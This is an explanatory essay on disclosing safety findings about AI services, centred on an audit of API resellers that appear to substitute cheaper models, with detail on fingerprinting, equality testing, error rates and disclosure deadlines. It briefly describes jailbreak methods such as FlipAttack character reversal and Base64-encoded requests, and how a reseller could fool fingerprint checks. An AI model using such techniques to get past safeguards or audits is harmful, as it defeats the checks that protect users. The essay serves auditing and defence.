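# Responsible disclosure of safety findings about AI services to model providers and to the researchers who used them

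## The parties, the terms and the audit used as the main example

Responsible disclosure means telling the people who can act on a flaw before telling the public. The practice comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a hole in a program writes privately to the company that makes it and publishes after the company has had time to fix it. Researchers now test AI services that other parties run, and some of their findings concern safety. A service may answer requests that it should refuse, give wrong medical answers, or deliver a different model from the one the customer paid for. Deciding whom to tell is harder than with software, because the model's developer, the business that sold access to it and the scientist who published results from it are often separate parties with different interests.

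*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares official access to well-known language models with access through unofficial resellers. The group, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, reported its findings to the models' developers and to researchers whose papers were affected, and received what it calls "partial acknowledgment". It has since revised the paper, including how it handles the resellers' identities.

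### Shadow APIs and why researchers use them

An API (application programming interface) lets a program send text to a model and get an answer back, usually for a fee that depends on the length of both. Model providers, such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, sell this access to their own models. Zhang and colleagues call a third-party service a shadow API if it gives indirect access in regions where official access is restricted. The reseller uses its own credentials upstream, issues keys to its customers, and seldom documents where their requests go. The official terms that Zhang and colleagues cite forbid reselling or redistributing keys.

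Regional limits account for much of the demand for resellers. Researchers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, and Anthropic bars sales in unsupported regions, yet major AI conferences receive many papers from China. Some customers cannot use the payment methods that the official provider requires, and some want a discount. Resellers do not always charge less, though. Of the three that the audit tested in depth, one sold OpenAI's models at a little over 70% of the official price, another charged 9% more than OpenAI, and the third charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash.

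The customer gives up the ability to check what happens to a request. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is so for relays, a broader term for services that forward requests to models. Encryption protects the connections from customer to relay and from relay to the next service, but the relay decrypts the message in between. It can therefore read the request, change the instructions, pick another model or edit the answer. It also controls the field in the response that names the model, so the customer can't use that field to confirm which model answered.

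Model substitution means serving a different model from the one advertised. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguishes full substitution, where a single substitute answers every request, from mixed routing, where some requests reach the advertised model and others do not. In both cases the customer loses provenance, the verifiable link between the advertised model and the model that produced the output.

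### How the audit worked

Zhang and colleagues began with the papers that two conferences, ICLR and ACL, accepted in 2024, of which 2,113 came with public code. They found 92 projects whose code used a language-model API. Of these, 21 called at least one shadow API, which is 22.8% of the 92 projects but only about 1% of the papers with code. The group then searched GitHub for the same reseller addresses, collected further addresses from the repositories they found, and repeated the search until it found no new ones. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

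This kind of search finds cases but does not measure how common they are, and it misses papers without public code. A reseller's address in a repository also does not prove that the published numbers came through that reseller. In its notices to authors, the group says only that the code "appears to call" one.

For the closer tests, which ran from September to December 2025, the group chose three services that were popular, open to the public and broad enough in their catalogues. The paper labels them A, E and H. Eight models at three services make 24 endpoints, an endpoint being one model at one service's address. The group put the same questions to the official APIs and to the resellers, averaged over three trials, and compared the results in several ways:

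- Accuracy on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, medical licensing questions and legal reasoning. All eight models took the mathematics and science tests, and one model from each provider took the other two.
- Resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. The group tried four attack methods and had another model score each answer for harmfulness.
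- Identity, mainly by fingerprinting. The tool, LLMmap, sends a set of chosen questions and looks for the known model whose answers most resemble the replies.

### What it found

Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed fingerprinting, meaning that the closest match was a model other than the one being sold. In four cases the match came from a different developer. For example, GPT-5 at services A and E looked like GLM-4-9B, and GPT-4o-mini at service H looked like Qwen2.5-7B, both small open models. In the other seven cases the match was another model from the same developer, and sometimes a better one. What service H sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5. A researcher who receives a larger model than she ordered still doesn't know which model produced her data, but a reseller that cheats its customers would not normally do it that way, and the tool may have confused two related models.

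The audit's most striking accuracy result came from MedQA, a set of questions from the United States medical licensing examination. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On the legal test, its score was 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. Yet it passed fingerprinting at all three services, so the fingerprints don't support the obvious explanation that the resellers had swapped the model. Altered instructions, different settings or stored answers could all lower accuracy without a change of model, as Wu and colleagues point out for relays in general. An auditor could safely report that these endpoints answered medical questions far worse than the official one, but there isn't enough evidence to report that the resellers had swapped the model.

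Nor was everything bad. Service E differed from the official APIs by an average of only 2.64% on the mathematics and science tests.

Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower and sometimes higher through resellers than through the official API. Under FlipAttack, a jailbreak that reverses the characters of a request, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API and 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. Anyone who had tested the model through a reseller would have reported it as considerably safer than it is. When the request was encoded in Base64, a standard text encoding, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through service A. Although the second score is double the first, both are close to zero, so I would put much less weight on this difference than on the Gemini gap.

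The revised paper limits the finding of deceptive claims to "a subset of audited shadow endpoints", a narrower conclusion than the first version's. Later work on newer models is consistent with this finding. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Nine gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones for at least one model, and seven of those nine were among the ten cheapest. The sample was not random, and the test detects a difference in behaviour but does not identify the model behind it.

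### The parties and what each can lose

The auditor is whoever runs the test. Zhang and colleagues concede that buying from shadow APIs may have broken the model providers' terms of service, so an auditor who reports a finding may also be reporting her own breach. Researchers therefore ask for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within stated rules. An auditor who gets the finding wrong falsely accuses a business and needlessly alarms the researchers who used its service.

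The audited service, here the reseller, could lose customers and perhaps its upstream accounts. It may be hard to find anyone to hold responsible. The group could verify an official Chinese internet registration for one of the 17 services and found a disclosed corporate entity behind another. Payment records often pointed to individuals.

Model providers lose revenue to resellers, and users may blame the named model for a substitute's mistakes. Providers also have regional restrictions to enforce, which gives them a reason, largely unrelated to research quality, to act on a report.

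Downstream authors, the researchers whose published work relied on the service, have the most to repair. Zhang and colleagues estimate that redoing the experiments would cost $50 to $500 in API fees per paper, plus about 40 hours of work. They reach a total of $115,000 to $140,000 by assuming that 30% of the 187 papers would need this, so the cost per paper is more useful. The damage to an author's reputation could be greater, and would often be undeserved, because no norm required anyone to verify an endpoint when most of these papers appeared.

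Readers are last in the chain and know the least. Someone who cites a benchmark score or builds on a safety result sees a model's name in the paper and cannot tell that the researchers used a reseller.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

The security community has spent about thirty years working out how to report flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a process in which the public learns of a vulnerability only after the vendor has received a report and had enough time to address it. In the simplest case, the researcher privately sends the vendor a report with the steps to reproduce the fault. Both sides then keep the finding from the public for a period called an embargo, while the vendor writes and distributes a fix. The finding is published afterwards.

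The reporter gives up immediate publication, which would reveal the flaw to attackers while users had no defence, and the vendor gives up permanent silence, which would let it ignore the flaw. Following the procedure also gives the reporter evidence of good faith if there is a legal dispute.

Some cases need a go-between, for instance when several vendors share the faulty component. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University does this work, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits it with a foundational role in establishing the practice. CERT/CC's guide to multi-party disclosure is widely used. Governments have since written the practice into law. United States civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt a disclosure process.

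### Where AI services fit the pattern badly

A good bug report identifies an input that crashes a particular version of the software. Language models rarely allow such a report because their output is probabilistic and, as Longpre and colleagues observe, they have no distinct exploited and unexploited states. Most consumer models are also accessed through APIs that hide the version from the customer, so a fault may stop reproducing after an unannounced change, leaving the reporter unable to show that it existed.

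Resellers make findings even harder to reproduce. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay-model pairs had gained or lost a flag. They had not measured how often a flag flips when the service stays the same, so they could not tell how many of the seven changes reflected a real change in service. If a relay sends only some requests to the genuine model, a recipient who tries a handful of test requests may also happen to reach that model every time. A report about an AI service therefore has to state a rate, with dates, settings and sample sizes, and the strength of its evidence depends on how often the test errs.

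A finding may also need to go to several companies, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper, argues for coordination centres that would route each report to every organisation concerned. At present, reporters have to do this themselves. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even where their models could plausibly have the same weakness. A problem at a single reseller can also involve several model providers. Each of the three services in the audit sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and none of those companies could see the whole problem from its own accounts.

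The party that could fix the fault may also have caused it. An early warning helps a software vendor, which usually wants its product to work. But a reseller that substitutes a cheap model on purpose profits from the fault, and a warning would let it supply the right model only while it is being tested. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not contact the resellers while observing them. Still, an auditor who sees only the answers cannot assume that a reseller is guilty, because requests may pass through several intermediaries, and the reseller that the customer deals with may itself have paid for a model it never received.

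The model provider has no patch to issue. It can close the reseller's account, which may stop the resale of its genuine models but do nothing about the counterfeit ones.

A software update protects its users from the day they install it, but correcting a reseller's service does not correct results already published. If a reseller switched to the genuine model tomorrow, a table of results from 2024 would be as unreliable as before, and its author could not tell from the reseller's answers alone which model had produced them. Only rerunning the experiment on an official endpoint would settle the matter, and the old model may no longer be on sale.

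The case for an embargo also depends on the type of finding. Keeping a working jailbreak secret protects people, because others could use it. Outsiders can't exploit the news that a service has substituted a model, and researchers may keep collecting data from that model until the auditor discloses the substitution. The CISPA audit produced both types of finding from the same three services.

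## Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to report

An auditor who suspects that a service delivers the wrong model can test for it in two ways. Fingerprinting searches for the closest known model. Model equality testing compares an endpoint's replies only with those from the official endpoint and checks whether they differ by more than chance. Zhang and colleagues used both, and the results conflict for several endpoints.

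Asking the model to identify itself would be simpler but is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and that several other open models named OpenAI as their developer, usually because they had been trained on text from OpenAI's models. A reseller can also put a false name in the hidden instructions sent with each request.

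### Fingerprinting with LLMmap

LLMmap sends eight questions, which Pasquini and colleagues chose from about 50 candidates. They looked for questions that different models answer differently but each model answers consistently, whatever its settings and instructions. The candidates included questions about the model's origins ("Who created you?"), harmful requests, ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. Refusals are useful because their wording differs from model to model and changes little with the instructions.

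A text-embedding model converts each question and reply into numbers that reflect its meaning. A small neural network combines these into a signature of 384 numbers. Pasquini and colleagues trained this network on pairs of conversations so that signatures from the same model are close together and signatures from different models are far apart. To identify an endpoint, the tool computes its signature and finds the nearest one in a database of known models.

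This method was right 91% of the time on 42 models, tested with instructions and settings not used in training. Accuracy fell to 81% for models that the developers left out of training and only added to the database. An auditor who adds a newly released model to the database without retraining the network can expect accuracy closer to 81%. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training on 18 more models, including all eight that they audited.

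The nearest signature may still be a poor match. The endpoint that service A sold as GPT-5 was nearest to GLM-4-9B, at a distance of 20.88, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 was 13.14 from its reference. Without knowing how close a genuine GLM-4-9B comes to its own reference, an auditor can't tell whether 20.88 is a good match or just the least bad of 60 signatures. Reporting that the endpoint did not match GPT-5 is safer than reporting that it was GLM-4-9B.

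Related models are the hardest to tell apart. LLMmap did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with a version that another company had trained further (fine-tuned). *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes a rerun of LLMmap on models derived from other models. The tool ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases, and among the top three in 11.

A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions are public and a reseller could forward them to the genuine model. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a service that altered the model's refusals and its descriptions of itself. The fingerprint's accuracy fell by more than half, though a different set of questions largely restored it. An honest service could also reduce accuracy by accident if it blocks sensitive requests with its own stock refusal, because this changes some of the replies the fingerprint depends on.

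### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to detect any change in a model's output, whatever the cause. Their method needs a trusted source for comparison. For an open model this can be the published weights, but for GPT-5 or Gemini it has to be the official API. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
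2. Collect about ten continuations of each prompt from the trusted source and ten from the service, at the same settings.
3. For every pair of continuations of the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character. Average this similarity for pairs within the trusted sample, for pairs within the service's sample, and for mixed pairs with one from each.
4. Calculate the distance between the samples, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy:

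distance = (average within trusted sample) + (average within service's sample) − 2 × (average of mixed pairs)

If both sources serve the same model in the same way, the mixed pairs are about as similar as the others and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone would produce, the auditor pools the continuations, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. The endpoint fails if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05.

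With ten continuations per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as watermarking or quantisation (storing the model's weights at lower precision to save memory). It detected every complete swap of one model for another, except swaps between Llama models, where it detected about three in four.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies sold Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and eleven failed. The companies included Amazon and Perplexity, which had the most failures. Gao and colleagues accuse none of them of swapping the model, but some of the differences were as large as a swap would produce. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo is. Since more than a third of the endpoints at these established companies failed, a failed equality test alone cannot show whether a reseller is dishonest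 or the difference comes from ordinary engineering.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test 66 times across the three services, and the endpoints failed 40 times. At their threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about three failures. This is good evidence that many of the endpoints behave differently from the official ones, but it doesn't show why.

Detection gets harder as the substitute gets closer to the original or handles a smaller share of requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a customer who sees only the text. Its text classifiers could not distinguish quantised copies from the originals, and its equality tests lost power when the service substituted only some requests. The tests lose power because the distance they use is a squared quantity. If a service sends a random fraction q of its requests to the substitute, the distance shrinks to q² times its value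 under a full swap, so substituting one request in ten reduces it to a hundredth of that value.

More sensitive methods exist, but most need access that the auditor of a reseller doesn't have. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model and checks how highly it ranks the words the service produced. This works for Llama, but an outside auditor cannot run a copy of GPT-5. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also considers secure hardware that can prove which model it runs, but the service would have to install that hardware.

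### Choosing the claim

Zhang and colleagues grade their claims by the evidence behind them, and stop short of the strongest.

| Claim | What it requires | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent behaviour | A measured difference from the official endpoint, for instance in accuracy, safety scores, response times or an equality test | Gemini-2.5-flash on medical questions at all three services |
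| Evidence consistent with substitution | A fingerprint that matches a specific other model | GPT-4o-mini at service H, nearest to Qwen2.5-7B |
| Deceptive model claim | The same kind of fingerprint, from an endpoint on commercial sale under a different model's name | The same endpoint, on sale at 9% above OpenAI's price |
| Intent to deceive | Evidence of what the operator knew and did | None, because the audit does not make this claim |

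Once an audit finds substitution, it needs no further technical evidence to find a deceptive claim. The service only has to sell the endpoint under another name, which is true of every endpoint in the audit. Zhang and colleagues write that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model is running, but later that a mismatch "establishes" a deceptive model claim. By their definition, service H also made such a claim about GPT-5-mini, although its customers may have received the larger GPT-5 instead.

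Most readers will take "deceptive" to imply a motive, whatever definition the paper gives. An auditor can avoid implying one by reporting the name the service sold the endpoint under, the model the endpoint most resembled, and how close the resemblance was.

### Error rates

Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints to measure how often their tests were wrong. Three served the advertised model. The others served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner. LLMmap flagged endpoints that served the advertised model in 3% of decisions and missed substitutes in 5%. For equality testing, the figures were 4.67% and 18.67%.

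The three substitutions copy patterns the group already suspected at the resellers. The group did not try quantised copies, fine-tuned models or services that substitute the model on only some requests, so the 5% miss rate may not hold for these cases.

The false-positive rate is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from repeated decisions about only three honest endpoints. Repetition measures random variation between sets of replies, but not how many honest endpoints would fail every time, for example because a service's content filter changes the replies. In the main audit, all eight official APIs, none of them accessed through a reseller, matched their own names. Even if those eight were a random sample of honest endpoints, eight passes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31%.

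Papers also differ in what they count as a false positive. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, which tests 16 models from 10 families, counts only flags against endpoints that serve the right model in the reference configuration. It doesn't count a flag against a reseller that serves the right model with altered settings, so a low false-positive rate does little to protect an auditor from wrongly accusing such a reseller of substitution.

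### How much one failed test proves

If the 3% false-positive rate is accurate and all 24 endpoints in the audit were honest, we would expect 24 × 0.03 = 0.72 false flags, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The audit found 11 mismatches, far too many for random error alone to explain. Random error could still explain one of them, which matters a good deal to the service concerned.

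To judge a single endpoint, the auditor also needs a prior, the probability of substitution before the test. Call the prior p, the false-positive rate α and the false-negative rate β. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of substitution after a failed test is

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

With a prior of 10% and LLMmap's error rates, the probability that an endpoint that fails the test is a substitution is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.027), or about 78%. If an auditor reported every such endpoint as a substitution, more than one report in five would be wrong. The probability falls to 24% with a prior of 1% and rises to 97% with a prior of 50%. The audits so far did not choose resellers at random, so their results can't be used to set the prior. An auditor would do better to give the probability for several priors.

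Now suppose that the endpoint also fails the equality test. Using 78% as the new prior, with that test's own error rates, raises the probability to about 98%. This calculation assumes that the tests err independently, so that honest endpoints that fail fingerprinting are no more likely than other honest endpoints to fail the equality test. They probably are more likely to fail it, because both tests use text from the same endpoint, and a hidden instruction or a changed setting would alter the text in both. If half of the honest endpoints that fail fingerprinting also fail the equality test, the second failure raises the probability only to about 85%.

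Repeating the fingerprint on another day helps rule out random variation, but not a cause that is present on both days. A different kind of evidence is more informative than a repeat. The audit's accuracy scores, for example, sometimes support the fingerprint and sometimes contradict it.

### Checking the fingerprint against other evidence

GPT-4o-mini at service H is probably the best-supported case of substitution. Its fingerprint was closer to Qwen2.5-7B's than the fingerprint of OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini was to its reference. It failed equality tests on both the mathematics and the science questions, and its mathematics score fell sharply. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93% in science, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but only 3.33% in mathematics, where the official model scored 14.44%. An auditor who had tried only the science questions could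 easily have missed the substitution.

The evidence conflicts for GPT-5 at services A and E. The fingerprint pointed to GLM-4-9B, a model not much larger than Qwen2.5-7B, but accuracy on the same competition mathematics fell by only 2 to 8 points. A model of that size could hardly have come so close to GPT-5, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent different requests to different models. Both endpoints also failed the equality tests, so an auditor could report with some confidence that they did not behave like GPT-5, but should leave open which models the services were running.

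### Innocent causes

In four of the seven mismatches between models from the same developer, the fingerprint matched a more expensive model than the one advertised. Service E charged $0.07 per million input tokens for Gemini-2.0-flash, but its fingerprint matched Gemini-2.5-flash, for which Google charges $0.30. The service would have lost money on every request unless it had a very cheap supply. Random error is unlikely to explain the result, because LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine Gemini endpoint in only 2% of decisions. A supplier further up the chain may be redirecting requests for the older model to the newer one.

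Service A produced the same mismatch but charged $0.71, so it could have made a profit. Zhang and colleagues describe this as charging a premium for a cheaper model, although their paper lists a higher official price for Gemini-2.5-flash than for Gemini-2.0-flash.

In two other mismatches, at services A and H, DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek-Chat. DeepSeek charges the same for both, and service A calls them "deepseek-v3.2-thinking" and "deepseek-v3.2", which suggests they are one model with its reasoning mode on or off. A service that lost this setting when forwarding the request would produce the same mismatch. The customer would still get worse answers and would be right to complain, but the cause might be a bug.

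Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy on medical questions fell by about 47 points even though the model passed fingerprinting. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services saved money by cutting the model's thinking budget, the amount of reasoning text it may generate before answering. A smaller budget would not change the fingerprint.

Some of their own figures count against this. DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without a reasoning mode, answered 73% of the same medical questions correctly through its official API, so a capable model can score well above 37% with reasoning switched off. On the mathematics questions, the length of Gemini-2.5-flash's output still varied by thousands of tokens at all three services, which would be odd if it had stopped reasoning there.

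The fall was almost the same at all three services. Each service's answer and the official one were either both right or both wrong on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the questions. Such a narrow range suggests a shared cause. The services may buy from the same supplier, or they may share software that drops a setting from Gemini requests. All three comparisons also used the auditors' own code and official baseline, so a fault in either would look the same. An auditor should rule out such a fault before writing to anyone.

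Official models can change too, sometimes without notice. The auditor should therefore collect official and reseller samples over the same hours and run the equality test on two batches from the official API. If those two batches fail the test, a failure by the reseller is very weak evidence that it serves a different model.

### The four-stage protocol

Zhang and colleagues propose four checks, and recommend avoiding any endpoint that fails one of them:

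1. Send at least 24 LLMmap questions. Flag the endpoint if the nearest model is not the advertised one, or if the distance exceeds 1.25 times the official baseline.
2. Run the equality test with a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.05, and flag the endpoint if the p-value is lower.
3. Run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions. Flag the endpoint if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5%, or if that of its response time exceeds 15% of the mean.
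4. Check whether the service has a verifiable registration and names a legal entity.

These thresholds suit a researcher who is deciding whether to use a service, because she loses little by avoiding an honest one, but an accusation needs stronger evidence. GPT-5 at service H passed the distance check at 16.24, just under the limit of about 16.43, but its standard deviation was 3.84, so it could easily have failed on a rerun. An auditor who runs the equality test on four benchmarks and flags an endpoint that fails any of them has up to about a 19% chance of flagging an honest one, if the tests are independent. Gao and colleagues, who used three sets of prompts, divided their threshold by three to allow for this.

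The protocol can also miss a serious fault because its third check measures whether accuracy is stable but does not compare it with the official figure. Gemini-2.5-flash at service E had the right fingerprint at a normal distance and passed the equality tests on both mathematics and science, yet it answered most of the medical questions wrong. If its scores were steady from session to session, it would have passed every technical check. Comparing the service directly with the official endpoint, on questions from the field in which people use the service, would close this gap.

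The registration check shows whether anyone could hold the operator to account. That is useful to know before paying, but an unregistered operator may serve exactly the model it advertises, so this check should not count as evidence of substitution.

### The evidence file

Because the service may have changed by the time anyone reads the report, the auditor has to preserve enough for someone else to check the work without access to the endpoint. Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of records for researchers who use resellers, and most of it suits an auditor as well. A complete file would contain:

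- the endpoint's full address, the exact model name requested, the price, proof of purchase, and the date and time of every session;
- every request and unedited reply, with settings, response times and token counts, for the service and for the official endpoint;
- the version of LLMmap, the list of models in its database, the nearest matches and their distances, and the official baseline;
- the prompts, sample sizes, thresholds and p-values of all equality tests, including those that the endpoint passed;
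- accuracy for each run at both endpoints, and the code that calculated it;
- the error rates assumed and where they come from;
- the innocent causes that the auditor checked, and those that remain possible;
- any interest that the auditor has in the result. Liang, for example, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies in the Llama study, and the paper states this.

The unedited replies are the most valuable part of the evidence. They could show whether Gemini-2.5-flash reasoned badly, answered under unexpected instructions or ran out of space before it finished. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

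The file should open with the claim, in words the evidence supports. For GPT-4o-mini at service H, the auditor could write that between September and December 2025 the endpoint failed equality tests against OpenAI's endpoint on mathematics and science questions, scored far lower in mathematics, and resembled Qwen2.5-7B more than any of the 59 other models in the database. The auditor should state in the next sentence that the cause is unknown.

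## Deciding whom to tell and in what order

Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, by default shares each report only with the party responsible for the fix until publication, because wider sharing has raised the risk of leaks and slowed patches. Telling one party works for software because that party can usually remove the flaw. With an AI service, several parties may each be able to repair a different part of the damage.

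| Recipient | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Close the reseller's accounts, warn customers, fix its own model | Cannot correct a counterfeit that runs on someone else's servers |
| Audited service | Explain or correct the fault, refund customers | May hide the evidence if it caused the fault |
| Other model providers | Check their own models for the same flaw | Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely |
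| Downstream authors | Stop collecting data, rerun experiments, correct papers | May have no official access for a rerun |
| Conference chairs | Change reviewing rules, handle corrections | Cannot establish which model answered |
| Coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Find contacts, bring several companies to one date | Cannot force anyone to act |
| Regulator | Investigate a business that makes false claims | Needs an operator it can identify and reach |
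| Users | Leave the service or check its answers | The auditor can usually reach them only by publishing |

A model provider may also be able to determine whether a reseller sent the auditor's test requests to it, which no outsider can do. If the auditor gives the provider the exact text and time of her requests, it can search its logs for them. Finding none would be strong evidence that the reseller had sent them elsewhere, although the reseller might have rewritten the requests or bought access through a cloud company that keeps separate logs. Companies don't keep logs forever, which is a reason to write to the provider soon after the last test.

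The auditor should finish testing before writing to the provider. If OpenAI closed the accounts that a reseller buys through, the reseller's endpoints might stop working or switch to another supplier the same day. Researchers who depend on the service would also lose access mid-project. A provider can investigate a reseller without knowing who its customers are, so the auditor should leave the researchers' names out of the report.

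Closing accounts may achieve little if the reseller can open new ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers instead reduce demand for resellers through academic pricing and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported region runs the queries. They also propose a small official service for checking a model's identity.

Downstream authors lose the most from delay, since some may still be collecting data. Conference chairs don't need to hear about individual papers until the authors have had time to respond, but they can change their rules without knowing which papers are affected. Zhang and colleagues want reviewers to flag an undisclosed or unverified third-party endpoint as they would a dataset of unknown origin.

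The maintainers of the resellers' software also belong on the list. Eleven of the 17 services in the audit run on open-source programs for redistributing model access, mostly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. If such a program drops the reasoning setting from Gemini requests, one change could fix several services. An auditor can ask the maintainers about this without naming a reseller.

### Whether to tell the audited service

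Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during the audit or the follow-up period, because the resellers could have responded by changing the endpoints or taking them offline. A warned reseller could also send only the auditor's account to the genuine model, and her clean result would then not hold for any other account.

Most of the operators are also anonymous, so an auditor often can't know whether the person who answers a support address controls the service, and she can't hold that person to an embargo. She can still invite comment, because a business that sells keys needs some way to hear from its customers, and an operator can reply without giving a name. Service H has a verifiable registration, so the difficulty hardly applies to it.

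An auditor who publishes without contacting the operator risks making an error that the operator could have helped catch. The operator may know why DeepSeek-Reasoner behaved like DeepSeek-Chat, or which supplier provided the Gemini access that did badly on medical questions. The operator's explanation would prove little by itself, but the auditor might be able to test it. If a reseller replied that it switches Gemini's reasoning off to save money, the auditor could run the same questions through Google's own API with reasoning off and see whether accuracy fell to about 37%. Without a reply, an innocent explanation may go untested, and the operator learns of the accusation only when it is published. This matters most if the auditor intends to name the service.

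The silence can also harm customers. The audit's measurements ended in December 2025, and anyone who kept asking medical questions through those Gemini endpoints may have kept getting mostly wrong answers. An honest operator might have corrected a lost setting in a day.

The reason Zhang and colleagues give is a good one only while the measurements last. Once the auditor has archived the final reply, the reseller can't alter it. Follow-up observation could prolong the silence indefinitely, so she should set an end date for the silence in advance. Silence also protects the measurements less once other people know about the findings. Zhang and colleagues were writing to authors on a rolling basis, and any of those authors could have asked the reseller what was going on.

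The best default is to preserve the evidence first and then invite the service to comment before publication. The auditor completes the evidence file, computes a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and deposits the hash with an outside archive. She then sends the service a summary of the measured differences and asks which supplier and settings it used, without identifying her test account. Two weeks is enough for an operator who wants to answer.

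There are exceptions in both directions:

- If the fault endangers people now and the service can stop it, for example because it shows customers one another's messages, the auditor should tell the service at once and accept that she may lose some evidence.
- If the auditor has specific grounds to expect harm from notice, such as threats from the operator or an investigation that the operator could frustrate by deleting records, she can publish without inviting comment. She should then give her reasons and correct any error promptly.
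- If the service is an ordinary company with a working security contact and nothing suggests deceit, she can treat it like a software vendor and tell it first. The established companies whose Llama endpoints failed equality tests are closer to this case than to service H.

The endpoint is worth retesting from a second account after the letter. If GPT-4o-mini at service H then began to resemble OpenAI's model, that would be suggestive but not proof, because a repeat test can give a different result by chance.

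### Setting a deadline

From 2021, Project Zero gave a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then allowed up to 30 more for users to install the patch. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule in *Policy and Disclosure*: the team now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Exceptions apply when attackers are already using the flaw, others have made it public, or the vendor asks for publication.

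Project Zero adopted disclosure deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero reports that by July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline. Over seven years, one vendor became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product. There was no comparison group, and vendors may also have become faster for other reasons.

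Silvanovich argues that language models have made secrecy less valuable. Attackers are more likely to find the same flaw independently, and they can work out its details from a patch almost immediately. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over whether a vendor has fixed each one.

Vendors objected that a tight deadline would push Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones, and that a company that couldn't meet it might stop trying. The team is shortening the period in stages partly for this reason. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* also quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up".

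AI companies have set different deadlines for the flaws they find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives vendors 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. These deadlines apply to reports from 1 January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default, though OpenAI reserves the right to publish in the public interest.

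None of these policies binds an outside auditor who reports to one of the companies. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google asks people who report to it for "reasonable advance notice" before publication. An auditor who gives Google or Anthropic 30 days is asking the company to act about as fast as it expects, or soon will expect, others to act.

### Deadlines without a patch

A substitution finding has no patch and offers attackers nothing to exploit, so the embargo only gives people time to check the facts and prepare. Thirty days should usually be enough, with two weeks for the service to comment and the rest for corrections.

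When a software vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and its own assessment of the vendor's response. An auditor can likewise stop waiting for a model provider that says it isn't responsible for the reseller, but she should still give the service and the authors the time she promised them.

Disclosing a new jailbreak needs more care. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google, which they quote, says such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Google is right, a deadline of 30 or even 90 days will often pass without a fix.

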